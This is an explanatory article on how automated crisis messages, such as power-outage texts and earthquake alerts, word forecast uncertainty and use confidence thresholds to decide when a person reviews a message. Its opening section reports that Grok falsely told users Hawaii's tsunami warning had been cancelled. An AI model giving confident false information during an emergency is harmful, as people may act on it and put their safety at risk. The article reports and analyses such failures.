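# Uncertain forecasts in automated crisis messages: how to word them and when to hand over to a person

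## Automated crisis messages and the forecasts behind them

An automated crisis message is one that software writes or sends to the public during an emergency or major disruption, without a person composing it at the time. Electric utilities use such messages to tell customers when power should return, and warning agencies use them to tell people that strong earthquake shaking is about to arrive. Many of these messages rest on forecasts, which are sometimes wrong, so an organisation that automates its messages has to decide how to word the uncertainty and how doubtful a forecast must be before a person takes over.

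The most common automated crisis message is probably the outage text. In August 2026, the Lithuanian grid operator ESO texted people after a storm that left 268,000 customers without electricity at its peak. It told them that it planned to restore their supply by 29 August, that storm damage might change the date, and that it would let them know if it did. klaipeda.diena.lt's *Po galingos audros* (2026) printed the text and the angry replies to it.

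An earthquake alert is much shorter. Apart from the signature, the full sample phone alert in *Be ShakeAlert Safe*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), is "Earthquake Detected! Drop, Cover, Hold On. Protect Yourself." USGS runs the ShakeAlert early warning system for California, Oregon and Washington.

Chatbots now answer questions during disasters too. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, wrongly said that the authorities had cancelled Hawaii's tsunami warning at 3:23 pm. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reported that the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 that night, and that Grok gave another user the correct answer four minutes after its false claim. Official chatbots make less obvious errors. When reporters for The Markup's *California's fire protection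 agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) asked the state fire agency's bot about a wildfire, it gave a six-day-old containment figure of 50%, when the true figure was 85%.

These cases differ in how much the software does. People wrote the earthquake alert's words long beforehand, and software only decides when to send them, whereas Grok generated its sentences on the spot. Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* describes a mixed case, in which a county emergency manager on the US Gulf Coast asked a chatbot for a graphic of a hurricane's winds and himself published the result, which was meteorologically wrong.

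### From outage report to text message

*Review of Processes for Establishing and Communicating Estimated Time of Restoration* (Hallenstein, Rich and Cordiano, 2019), an audit for Florida's utility regulator, describes how Duke Energy Florida handles outages on an ordinary day. The utility has more than 1.8 million customers, and its process is fairly typical. Customers report an outage by phone, website, app or text. The reports go into an outage management system, which opens a ticket for the fault and estimates the restoration time (utilities write ETR or ERT) from the type of outage, the equipment affected and past repairs. The system then sends the estimate to customers by text, email, phone call, app and other channels.

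The forecast in this chain can be simple arithmetic. Oracle's *Understanding Storm Management Calculations*, the manual for one such product, describes how the software estimates when a fault that no crew has yet inspected will be repaired. It starts from the current time and adds four historical averages: the damage assessment crew's drive, the assessment, the repair crew's drive, and the repair. The averages can vary with district, shift, season and type of storm. One optional setting gives every outage of the same type in an area the latest time calculated for any of them, and another rounds the result. The software outputs a single clock time without a probability.

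A single restoration time leaves out how widely repair times vary. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process*, examined outage records from four US utilities and found that events with the same number of outages took anything from minutes to days to clear, with a long tail of slow ones. Crews also tend to finish the easy jobs early, so the last customers wait disproportionately long. At one utility, the standard deviation of the restoration time was about as large as its mean, even for very large events.

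Once the forecast is made, the system words the message, usually by filling in the time in a template, and then sends it. OUC, a Florida utility, lists three texts in *What type of outage text messages can I receive?*: a first alert, with an estimated restoration time if the utility has one; an update if the estimate changes significantly; and a notice that power is back.

People can intervene at several points in this chain. Before any storm, staff choose the averages, the rounding and the template. During an outage, Duke's field crews can correct the estimate from portable devices, and Oracle's software skips any outage for which a crew or dispatcher has entered a time. Green Mountain Power posts no time until crews have seen the damage (*A Few Things to Know About Estimated Restoration Times (ERTs)*), whereas Toronto Hydro makes preliminary estimates from past data, which crews revise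 on arrival (*Estimated times of restoration (ETRs)*). In storm mode, a utility's operating state after major damage, people take over estimates that software makes on ordinary days. Escalation means passing a message or a whole event to a person who decides what to send. An escalation trigger is any condition that causes this, such as low confidence, bad data, an unfamiliar event or a high-stakes subject.

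When nobody checks an automated message before it is sent, errors in the data reach the people who receive it. A fault in San Francisco cut power to about 9,400 customers of the utility PG&E. The fault involved two circuits, and the notification software attributed it to a larger device upstream. KTVU's *PG&E mistakenly notified 120K customers of SF power outage* reported that 120,000 customers received outage notices. PG&E corrected the system within 30 minutes.

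Earthquake alerts leave no time for a person to step in during the event. ShakeAlert detects earthquakes that have already started; it does not predict them. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning Overview* describes how sensors pick up the quake and a processing centre estimates its location, size and shaking within seconds. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system issues a message that partner organisations turn into phone alerts. The damaging waves travel at about 2.5 miles per second, so they take about 20 seconds to reach a town 50 miles away. In that time, the system has to detect the quake, estimate the shaking and deliver the alert, and people have to read it. De Groot, speaking for the system in LAist, counts even three seconds spent puzzling over the phone as wasted. People apply their judgement months or years ahead, when they set the thresholds and the wording.

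### What a confidence figure refers to

Forecast confidence is the probability the system gives that a stated claim, such as "power back by 10 pm", will be true. A figure such as 80% applies to that claim and not to the model as a whole, since one forecast can strongly support some claims and barely support others.

A system built on Seattle's outage records makes the point with real numbers. Jaech, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Prediction of the Duration of Distribution System Outages*, trained neural networks on 15 years of data from the city's utility. Their system produces a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that spreads probability over all possible durations, and recalculates it whenever a crew files a report. For one outage that in the end lasted three hours, the opening forecast could yield any of three figures for the customer:

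- 3.5 hours, the most likely duration
- 6.2 hours, the mean
- 9.2 hours, the time within which power had an 80% chance of returning

The curve implied by the first two figures gives about a 29% chance that power returns within 3.5 hours and about a 59% chance within 6.2 hours. A utility that published the "most likely" time of 3.5 hours as a deadline would therefore, by its own forecast, expect to miss it seven times in ten. Two early reports then left the cause unclear and pushed the 80% time out to nearly 13 hours. Two hours in, a crew found a dead crow, and the 80% time dropped to about three more hours.

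Whether customers can trust an 80% figure depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 80% of the claims given an 80% chance come true. A single outage cannot show this. If a utility gives "by 10 pm" an 80% chance and power returns at 11, the forecast may still have been sound, because about one such claim in five should fail. Checking calibration requires many past claims, grouped by their stated probability. Jaech and colleagues scored their forecasts on likelihood, error and correlation, but reported no calibration check. They also excluded outages longer than 24 hours, which tend to come from major storms, so their results give little guidance on the cases where customers are most anxious for an answer. Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful, because a utility that gave every customer the long-run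 spread of all its outages might be well calibrated without telling customers anything about their own street.

Some percentages in utility messages refer to a share of customers rather than confidence in a forecast. PSEG Long Island's *Estimated Restoration Times* describes a "global" estimate after a major storm, which is the time by which the company expects to have restored power to 90% of affected customers. The estimate does not include how likely the company is to meet that time.

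Warnings can fail through false alarms, when no event follows, or misses, when an event occurs without a warning. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent out alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that did not exist. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the system had misread signals from five seismometers. Faulty communications garbled the signals from three, one instrument malfunctioned, and one picked up local noise. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* counts 12 misses between October 2019 and September 2023, when the system sent 41 public alerts. In seven of the misses the system put the earthquake in the wrong place, and in five it underestimated the magnitude. Errors in power restoration estimates are mostly about timing, with power returning well before or after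 the stated hour.

### A storm outage that begins at noon

Suppose a storm cuts power to a neighbourhood at noon, and the utility's system produces the following forecast.

| Claim | Forecast confidence |
|---|---|
| Power back by 3 pm | 10% |
| Power back by 6 pm | 50% |
| Power back by 10 pm | 80% |
| Power back by 2 am | 90% |

All four rows come from the same forecast. "By 2 am" is more likely to be right than "by 6 pm" because it covers every case in which power returns by six and adds the eight hours after that. But a household deciding whether to move the contents of its freezer learns less from "by 2 am". A range also has its own chance of being right, which is 70% for "between 3 pm and 10 pm".

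Suppose the software can give only one time and fills the template with the median forecast: "Power will be back at 6 pm." The word "will" makes a 50% chance sound certain. If the utility sent this message in a hundred storms like this one, customers would still be without power at 6 pm in about fifty of them, and at 10 pm in about twenty. Some customers would have acted on the estimate. Hallenstein and colleagues note that customers use such estimates to decide whether to evacuate or buy a generator and when to return home.

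A standard first estimate could do worse. Pacific Power's *How we restore power* explains that the company initially sets the restoration time at about three hours from the first report, a figure based on its system average. In this storm that would mean 3 pm, a claim with one chance in ten. (Pacific Power's map can show "Assessing" in severe weather, when crews cannot give accurate times.)

The figures also go out of date, so a message that was reasonable at noon can be too confident by evening even though nobody has made a mistake. If the power is still off at six o'clock and there is no other news, the half of the forecast in which it came back earlier no longer applies. Of the remaining 50 percentage points, 30 fall before 10 pm, so the chance of power returning by 10 pm drops from 80% to 60%. The chance of it returning by 2 am drops from 90% to 80%.

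### Predictions, conditions and commitments

The Lithuanian text contained three kinds of statement. ESO predicted that power would return by 29 August, gave a condition on which the prediction depended (storm damage could shift the date), and made a commitment to write again if the date moved. It could commit to sending another text because that was within its control, while repairing a wrecked network by a given day was not, or not fully. Many readers seem to have taken the date as a plan to leave them without power for a week, and ESO had to explain that its dates were preliminary. One woman reported that she had received the same text and that her power was already back that morning.

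Utility spokespeople combine the same elements. In Memphis, also in August 2026, the head of the city's utility expected to restore power to the "very vast majority" of customers by Thursday evening, but called this a preliminary estimate that might change as crews learned more about the damage. According to WKNO's *MLGW warns of multi-day power restoration after severe storms* (2026), he also said the utility aimed to have a fuller assessment of individual schools by Sunday evening so that parents could plan. This is close to a commitment, and it would have been useful even if the Thursday estimate had turned out to be wrong.

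For the noon outage, a message with all three might read, "Power will probably be back by 10 pm if the wind drops this afternoon. We will text you again at 5 pm." A conditional message like this names the condition its forecast depends on, so the customer knows what to look out for, which "Conditions may change" doesn't achieve. The number behind it needs some care, because the 80% for 10 pm already averages over calm and windy afternoons. Suppose the wind has a 75% chance of dropping, and the probability that power returns by 10 pm is 95% if it drops and 35% if it doesn't. The average is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35, or 80%. The two separate figures are more useful than their average to a customer who can see from the trees outside whether the wind has dropped.

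A utility can still make commitments when its forecast is poor, as long as they don't depend on the forecast. A holding message gives no forecast but states what is being done and when the next update will come. To keep that promise, the utility only has to send the update.

### Three positions and what divides them

One view is that the message should state the uncertainty in words, as a probability, or as a range (a hedged message), so that people can weigh it against their own needs. Another is that the sender should settle the uncertainty beforehand by choosing a claim it can safely make, then send one plain statement. A third is that software should not handle doubtful cases alone, and a person should decide what goes out when forecast confidence falls below some level (the confidence threshold).

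They disagree on four questions: how readers understand and act on a message that states its uncertainty, whether anyone can trust the confidence figure in an unusual event, whether people can take over in time and improve the message when they do, and who is accountable for an automated message that proves wrong.

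## How a confidence threshold decides who handles the message

A single system can follow all three positions at different levels of confidence. It can send a plain statement when the forecast is nearly certain, add a hedge when it is less certain, and pass the message to a person when it is doubtful. The organisation has to decide at what confidence levels the system switches from one to the next. It can work these out from the harm a wrong message would do, the harm a vaguer message would do, and the staff time a handover would take.

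### When a system should decline to answer

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that is allowed to decline a case. Suppose a right answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and declining has a penalty of c. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than c, which means when p is above 1 − c. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and the system answers whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact value of p, only which side of the threshold it falls on.

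The penalties need not run from 0 to 1. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) cover the general case in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of systems that can abstain. They give a right answer the lowest penalty, a wrong answer the highest, and declining a penalty in between. The confidence threshold is then (wrong − declining) ÷ (wrong − right). If declining had a higher penalty than being wrong, the system would never decline.

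This rule closely resembles the cost-loss framework used in weather forecasting. Someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L should pay when the probability of the bad event is greater than C/L. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, use the framework to value outage forecasts for utilities that must decide where to send repair crews before a storm. They report the value over a range of C/L, so each utility can look up the value for its own ratio. For an automated message, the bad event is a message that proves wrong, and the protection is to have a person look at it.

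Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining and does not account for what happens to the case afterwards. In an emergency, somebody has to take it over, and that person takes time and makes mistakes. Research on "learning to defer" includes the person in the calculation. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with first framing the problem, with the human expert's decisions included in the penalty. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train a model that either predicts or hands the case to an expert. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) combines a fixed penalty for using the expert with a further penalty if the expert gets the case wrong.

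A fixed penalty does not allow for differences between cases. A dispatcher may be excellent at judging a blown transformer but no better than the software at judging a flooded substation. A system that learns to defer should send the dispatcher the transformer case and either handle the substation case itself or send it to someone else.

### Three bands for the outage message

The following costs are in arbitrary units, and only their ratios matter.

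- A plain message costs nothing if it is right and 50 if it is wrong.
- A hedged message costs 2 because it is less useful, plus 20 if it is wrong. The penalty is smaller because the customer had some warning.
- Human review costs 4 for the reviewer's time. The reviewer still sends a wrong message 5% of the time, which adds 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so review costs 6.5 in all.

If the forecast confidence is p, the expected loss is 50(1 − p) for a plain message and 2 + 20(1 − p) for a hedged message. For human review, it is 6.5 whatever p is. The plain and hedged messages have the same expected loss when 30(1 − p) = 2, which gives p = 0.933. The hedged message and human review have the same expected loss when 20(1 − p) = 4.5, which gives p = 0.775. So the system should send a plain message above about 0.93, hedge between about 0.78 and 0.93, and escalate to human review below that.

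The table applies these costs to the forecast for the noon outage.

| Claim | Forecast confidence | Plain | Hedged | Human review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power back by 3 pm | 10% | 45 | 20 | 6.5 | Escalate |
| Power back by 6 pm | 50% | 25 | 12 | 6.5 | Escalate |
| Power back by 10 pm | 80% | 10 | 6 | 6.5 | Hedge |
| Power back by 2 am | 90% | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | Hedge |

The system sends a hedged message for "by 10 pm" and hands "by 6 pm" over to a person. None of the four claims meets the confidence threshold for a plain message, so a restoration time given without a hedge would have to be later than 2 am.

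The decision on "by 10 pm" is close, with an expected loss of 6 for a hedged message and 6.5 for review. If the power is still off at 3 pm and there is no other news, the chance of its returning by 10 pm has fallen from 80% to about 78%. A few minutes later the chance falls below the threshold and the case goes to a person. By 6 pm the chance is 60% and the expected loss for a hedged message is 10.

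The bands also depend on how much harm a wrong message does. Suppose one household relies on powered medical equipment, so that a wrong message does twice the harm. The loss from a wrong plain message is now 100, and a wrong hedged one adds 40. For "by 10 pm", which is 80% likely to be right, the expected loss is 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 10 for the hedged message and 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 9 for review. This household's message should therefore go to a person, although most of the street should get the hedged text.

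Much of the disagreement about wording is about two of these numbers. If a hedge confuses people or leads them to ignore the message, its penalty is higher than 2. Above 3.9, the middle band disappears, because at every level of confidence either a plain message or a person has a lower expected penalty. The system would then have a single threshold at 0.87, which is Chow's rule with two choices. The penalty of 20 for a wrong hedged message depends on customers noticing the hedge. If they read "probably by 10 pm" as "by 10 pm", a wrong hedged message does as much harm as a wrong plain one.

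The 5% error rate for reviewers is also a demanding assumption, because a person cannot turn a 50% forecast into a 95% one just by examining it more closely. A reviewer who simply approves "by 6 pm" will be wrong half the time, which brings the expected cost of review to 4 + 25 = 29, more than that of sending the message unreviewed. To get down to 5%, the reviewer has to do something the software could not, such as phone the crew, choose a later time, or send a holding message. For "by 6 pm", review has a lower expected cost than a hedged message only if the reviewer is wrong less than 16% of the time.

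The information a reviewer receives therefore matters as much as who the reviewer is. The system in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) chooses an expert and a source of information together, before seeing what the source contains, and counts the fees for both. The same source may correct one expert's mistake but add little to another's judgement. In the noon outage, a photograph of the damage might be worth paying for if the reviewer is a line engineer, but worth little if the reviewer works in communications.

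### Choosing the time as well as the treatment

The bands apply to a claim that has already been chosen, but the software also has to choose which time to put in the message. The penalties above can't be used to make that choice because they don't include one for naming a time that is needlessly late. As a result, "by 2 am" scores better than "by 10 pm", and "by next Friday" scores better than either.

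Bogireddy, Muthukaruppan and Carls (2025) do include such a penalty in *Predicting Estimated Times of Restoration for Electrical Outages Using Longitudinal Tabular Transformers*. They work for Exelon, a US holding company, and built their model on outage records from six of its utilities. Exelon's customer surveys showed that people mind much more when power returns later than promised than when it returns earlier, so the penalty counts each hour late five times as much as each hour early. Errors of more than eight hours on the early side count double.

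These costs imply a confidence level. Imagine moving the published time one minute later. If the power would still have been off at the old time, the change saves five units, and if it would already have been back, the change costs one. Let q be the probability that power is back by the published time. The gain and the loss balance when 5(1 − q) = q, so q = 5/6, or about 83%. The utility should publish the time by which it has a five-in-six chance of restoring power. (The result is exact only while errors stay within eight hours. The extra charge for very early restoration pulls the best time forward somewhat.)

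In the noon outage, the 83% point falls between 10 pm and 2 am, at about 11:20 pm if the chance of restoration is spread evenly over those four hours. A utility that always published this time would still expect to miss it in one outage in six. Under the costs used for the three bands, a claim with 83% confidence should carry a hedge.

On storms held back for testing, the Exelon model's lopsided error was a median of 36.9% lower across the six utilities than that of the times the utilities published during the same storms. Some of that gain is expected because the researchers trained the model to minimize the same penalty they scored it on, and the utilities' estimates weren't designed to do that. But the ordinary root mean squared error, which weights late and early estimates equally, also fell at all six. A more serious limit is that some test storms came before some of the training storms,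 so the results show how well the model fills gaps among past storms rather than how well it forecasts future ones.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

To place a claim in a band, the software needs a probability for that claim. The Seattle model described earlier outputs a curve of possible durations, which gives the chance of restoration by any hour.

Quantile regression predicts quantiles without assuming a particular shape of curve. A quantile is the value below which a chosen share of outcomes falls, so the 80% quantile of restoration time is the time by which power returns in 80% of cases. The method trains a model to predict a quantile by penalising errors on one side more heavily than on the other, so Exelon's five-to-one penalty leads to the 5/6 quantile. Bogireddy and colleagues predict the 1/2, 5/6 and 9/10 quantiles together. They add a non-negative amount to each quantile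 to get the next, so the model never gives a 90% time that is earlier than its 83% time.

*Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025) describes another approach, "deep ensembles", which trains several neural networks independently and combines their predictions to estimate uncertainty. If 16 out of 20 models predict that power will be back by 10 pm, the confidence is roughly 80%. The estimate is only reliable if the models differ enough from one another, because models trained on the same records can all agree on a wrong answer.

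Whatever the method, the organisation has to compare its confidence figures with what happened. A calibration curve plots the share of past claims that came true against their stated confidence, so a perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Suppose that only 75% of the claims given 80% confidence came true. The system chose a hedged message for them because it expected an average loss of 6. The average loss was actually 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 7, and review would have had a lower loss of 6.5. Calibration errors do the most damage near a threshold. If claims stated at 97% come true 99% of the time, the system still sends the plain message and the error does no harm.

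Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off when they contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. A utility whose software is overconfident about fallen trees, for example, might set one threshold for them and another for equipment faults. Hendrickx and colleagues also advise against applying the rule directly to estimated confidence scores, and prefer to derive the threshold from the costs and the error rates measured on past cases. The alternative to separate thresholds is to correct the scores first, so that 80% means the same thing for every class and one threshold is enough. Separate thresholds need more data, because each must be based on enough past cases of its own kind.

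Ten thousand outages in one storm share the same wind, crews and forecast error, so they do not amount to ten thousand separate tests. A utility's calibration curve may therefore have many points but draw on only a handful of storms. Golkar and colleagues found that the six-hour periods with the most outages in their test year fell within just 18 storm weeks. Treating each period as independent would have made their margins of error about three times too narrow.

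### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction widens or narrows an existing model's ranges until they contain the actual outcome in a chosen share of past cases. It has a mathematical guarantee and doesn't assume the errors follow a particular distribution.

Suppose a utility wants its forecast ranges to include the actual restoration time 90% of the time, and it has records of 99 past outages that it did not use to train its model. It uses the model to generate a range for each outage, then scores the range by how many hours outside it the actual restoration time fell. If the time fell inside, the score is negative and its size is the distance to the nearer end. The utility sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If that score is 1.5 hours, it extends every new range by 1.5 hours at each end. A raw forecast of "between 4 pm and 9 pm" becomes "between 2:30 pm and 10:30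 pm".

The guarantee comes from ranking the new outage's score, which nobody knows yet, among the 99 old ones. If the new outage is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest old score, in which case the widened range contains the true time. With other numbers of past cases, rounding can make the chance slightly higher than 90%, so the guarantee is "at least 90%".

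This works only if the new outage is of the same kind as the old ones. The technical term is exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. If someone shuffled the new outage in among the old ones, nothing would distinguish it from them. A kind of storm the region has never had breaks this condition, and so does a change in how the utility sends out its crews.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose one outage in nine comes from a hurricane. If the ranges hold for 95% of ordinary outages but only 50% of hurricane outages, they still hold for 90% overall. A "90% range" would then badly mislead a customer in a hurricane, even though the method meets its guarantee.

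Golkar and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of how many homes in each US county would lose power. They fitted the raw ranges on data from 2022, set the adjustment on 2023 and tested the result on 2024. The ranges were meant to contain the actual number for 90% of events, but did so for 86.1% overall and for fewer than half of tropical cyclone events. Making a separate adjustment for each type of hazard corrected most of the shortfall and widened the ranges by 11%. To use this version for live forecasts, a utility would also have to predict the type of hazard, because the researchers took it from reports filed after each storm.

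Their work also shows how easily the past cases can lose their independence. They used the 2023 data not only to set the adjustment but also to choose the model and decide when to stop training it, and they warn that the 86.1% is probably too favourable as a result. When they added the training year to the calibration data, coverage got worse, because a model makes smaller errors on cases it has already seen, so the ranges come out too narrow.

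*Spatio-Temporal Conformal Prediction for Power Outage Data* (2024) presents a method that produces ranges for the number of outages across US states. For restoration messages, a conformal range can trigger escalation. If the 90% range for a street runs from 3 pm until the following morning, the software can't give a useful time, and a holding message or a call to the crew would help more.

### How many messages to automate

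Raising the confidence threshold makes the automated messages more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Chow analysed this trade-off in 1970, and Hendrickx and colleagues describe the usual way to plot it, with accuracy against the share of cases the system declines.

Suppose a utility has 1,000 messages to send and its confidence scores are well calibrated. It has 97% confidence in 400 of them, 90% in 300, 80% in 200 and 50% in 100. The next table uses the same costs as before. The software sends a plain message when confidence is above 93% and hedges any other message that it doesn't hand to a person.

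| Escalate below | Messages automated | Wrong among those automated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 | 13.2% | 4,200 |
| 0.775 | 900 | 9.1% | 3,650 |
| 0.85 | 700 | 6.0% | 3,750 |
| 0.93 | 400 | 3.0% | 4,500 |

The error rate falls with each row of the table, but the total cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.775 and then rises. At the strictest setting, people review 600 messages, most of which the system could have sent with hedged wording. A utility that judged its system only by the accuracy of the automated messages would favor this setting, even though it costs more than never escalating.

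Some organisations will find it easier to start from a limit than from costs. They can set a maximum error rate and automate as much as possible within it, or set the number of cases their staff can review and keep the error rate as low as that allows. If staff can review only 100 messages, the utility should give them the 100 with the lowest confidence. This requires only that the messages be ranked correctly, so the probabilities themselves can be somewhat inaccurate. During a major storm, the limit on staff will often set the threshold, since a surge of cases raises the cost of each review and shifts the bands.

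### Triggers that a confidence score misses

The calculations so far assume that a doubtful case gets a low score. Some of the most dangerous cases get a high one.

Old data are a common reason for a confidence score to be wrong. Suppose the feed from the field crews stops updating at noon. At 6 pm the software still uses the noon forecast and gives "by 10 pm" an 80% chance, when the true figure is 60%. It sends a hedged message that a person should have seen. The confidence score cannot reveal the problem, because the software calculated it from the same old data. A separate check on the age of the latest report would catch it. The California fire agency's chatbot, which gave out a containment figure that was six days old, needed such a check.

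Missing data can be harder to notice than old data, because software may treat a gap as a sign that nothing is wrong. In the national outage record that Golkar and colleagues used, 46.3% of the entries they needed were missing. They left these out, because filling them with zeros would have recorded counties as having power when nobody knew whether they did. Gaps can also be informative. The Exelon model learns from missing crew assignment times, which indicate that no crew has been assigned yet. A live system has to distinguish this from a crew database failure, which may look identical in the data.

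Disagreement between models is another warning that an average can hide. If one model gives "by 10 pm" a 95% chance and another gives it 65%, the average is 80% and the system sends a hedged message. On its own, the first forecast would lead to a plain message and the second to escalation, and the two may rest on different assumptions about what is broken. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems that decline a case when the models in an ensemble strongly disagree. A person can then find out why, perhaps because only one model has received the latest damage report.

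A system needs a separate detector for unfamiliar events. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the training data include similar cases but the outcome varies, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. Most models that map inputs to predictions can detect only ambiguity. They learn how wind speed and damage relate to repair time, but not which combinations of wind and damage are normal, so they may make confident forecasts in conditions where the learnt pattern no longer holds. The Seattle model is an example, since its developers excluded outages longer than 24 hours. A novelty detector compares the new event with the training records, for instance by measuring its distance from the most similar past outages. It can run before the forecast and prevent it, and an organisation can add it to an existing system without retraining anything.

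Other cases should go to a person because of their subject, however confident the forecast. A customer may reply to an outage text that a ventilator is running on its battery, or ask whether the cable lying across the garden is live. A 97% chance of power by 10 pm has no bearing on whether the battery will last until then. A fixed list of such subjects is safer than a threshold, even one that gives errors on them a very high weight, because the list doesn't depend on anyone having estimated the weight or the probability correctly.

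The simplest way to combine triggers is to escalate if any one of them fires. Four independent triggers that each catch 5% of messages will together escalate about 18.5%. The system should also record which trigger fired, so that a reviewer sees "crew data four hours old" and knows whom to phone, instead of seeing only "low confidence". Hendrickx and colleagues note that when several triggers can fire for the same message, the system has to check them in a sensible order to identify the reason.

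A trigger can limit the automated alert without handing the case over completely. A warning system can score data quality separately from danger and use the data score to cap the alert's strength, so that poor data cannot produce the strongest alert. Combining the two scores into one would lose the distinction. If the system multiplied them, a danger of 0.9 with data quality of 0.5 would come out at 0.45, the same as a danger of 0.45 with perfect data. But the first case needs better data at once, while the second may only need watching.

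For the noon outage, a cap might allow a plain message only if a crew has reported within the last hour, and no more than a hedged message if the latest report is older. A cap would work less well for public warnings of immediate danger, where bad data are a better reason to bring in a person than to soften the warning. A trained operator can look into a softened alert, but a household may have no other source of information, and the data may be poor because the disaster has knocked out the sensors.

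### Why entry and exit need different levels

Forecasts change often during an outage. In the Exelon records, the median outage had 12 revisions and one in twenty had more than 50. With a single threshold, a case whose confidence stays close to it will keep moving between the software and a person. Suppose the threshold is 0.775 and the confidence in "by 10 pm" runs 0.79, 0.77, 0.79, 0.76, 0.80 over an hour. The software sends a hedged message, then twice hands the case to a person and takes it back. The reviewer loses the case before finishing the phone call, and the customer may get a time, then a holding message, then the time again, although the forecast has barely changed.

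The usual solution, also used in thermostats, is to set one level for entering a state and another for leaving it. The system might escalate when confidence falls below 0.775 but take the case back only when it rises above 0.85. In the sequence above, the case then goes to a person once and stays there. The drawback is that people keep some cases the software could handle at lower cost. At a confidence of 0.84, a hedged message would cost 5.2 and review costs 6.5. The gap between the levels should be just wide enough to exceed the forecast's normal fluctuations. If it is wider, staff will keep cases long after the doubt has cleared. The boundary between plain and hedged messages also needs two levels, so that "probably" does not come and go from one text to the next.

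To steady the forecast itself, Bogireddy and colleagues penalise their model during training if its published time moves by more than an hour between revisions. That reduces needless changes, but such a penalty can also slow the response to real news, such as a crew finding a second broken pole. An organisation can avoid this problem by letting a confirmed field report override both the steadied forecast and the exit level.

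## The case for telling the public how uncertain the forecast is

People who favor stating the uncertainty argue that customers already assume it. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviews 327 studies and cites several in which large majorities inferred uncertainty from a forecast that gave only one value. A text that reads "Power will be back at 6 pm" therefore leaves customers to guess how far to trust it, even though the utility has a more informative forecast. One customer might add half an hour, while another who remembers the last storm might expect no power all evening.

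A single value can also be far less likely than it looks. In *More Certain Decisions from Less Certainty?*, Boucher, who works on preparedness at the US National Weather Service, gives the example of a forecast high of 100 degrees. Boucher puts the chance of exactly that temperature at about 20%, even though it is the most likely single value. Similarly, the "most likely" duration for the Seattle outage had a 29% chance of being long enough.

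### Why the same odds lead to different decisions

The main argument is that costs differ between households and the sender doesn't know them. In the noon outage, there is a 20% chance that power will still be off at 10 pm. Suppose one customer has $200 worth of tropical fish that will die if their pump is still off then, and a battery pump costs $10. Under the cost-loss rule, this customer should buy the pump if the chance of a late return is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. A family next door would pay $300 to avoid a cold night, and a hotel room costs $150, so it should book only if the chance is above 50%. At 20%, the fish owner should buy the pump and the family should wait.

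| What the two households do | Fish owner's expected cost | Family's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither prepares, because both take "by 10 pm" as certain | $40 | $60 | $100 |
| Both prepare, because the text tells them to expect a night without power | $10 | $150 | $160 |
| Each decides from the 20% chance | $10 | $60 | $70 |

No single instruction reduces the total to $70. The gain depends on the two households' thresholds being on opposite sides of 20%. If every recipient's threshold were below 20%, the utility could tell everyone to prepare. Earthquake alerts are close to this case because dropping to the floor takes almost no effort.

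People do seem to have such thresholds. Lambrecht, Olman and colleagues (2025), in *Tailoring Probabilistic Information to Community Needs*, surveyed the public and the weather service's partner organisations in five areas of the western United States about forecast graphics. Some named a threshold for changing their plans, such as two inches of snow for staying home. One organisation noted that the graphic gave a 14% chance of more than four inches, and that even that much snow would raise its avalanche risk only slightly. Institutions can make their thresholds explicit. NOAA (2009), the weather service's parent agency, described how US air traffic authorities can reroute aircraft when the probability of thunderstorms passes a preset level.

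The National Weather Service has pursued this aim for years. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) notes that all prediction is uncertain and that many users neither have nor apply information about the uncertainty. The National Weather Service (2013) included a section on quantifying and communicating forecast confidence in its roadmap, and its *NWS 2023 Strategic Plan* (2023) includes an objective to build staff's ability to understand, interpret and communicate probabilities. *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support* reports that the service is calling on its regional offices to use more probabilistic information, but that this information is harder to convey than a single value.

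Ripberger and colleagues found that in nearly all the studies comparing simple probabilistic forecasts with single values, people given the probabilistic forecast decided better, trusted it more or understood it better. Most of those studies concern weather, and few if any concern text messages about broken power lines. Lambrecht and colleagues add that too much probability information can overwhelm people, and they advise forecasters to build the forecast around thresholds people already use. For an outage, those might be a child's bedtime or the hour when a typical backup battery runs out, so a utility could give only the odds that power will be back by one or two such times.

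### Six ways to word the same forecast

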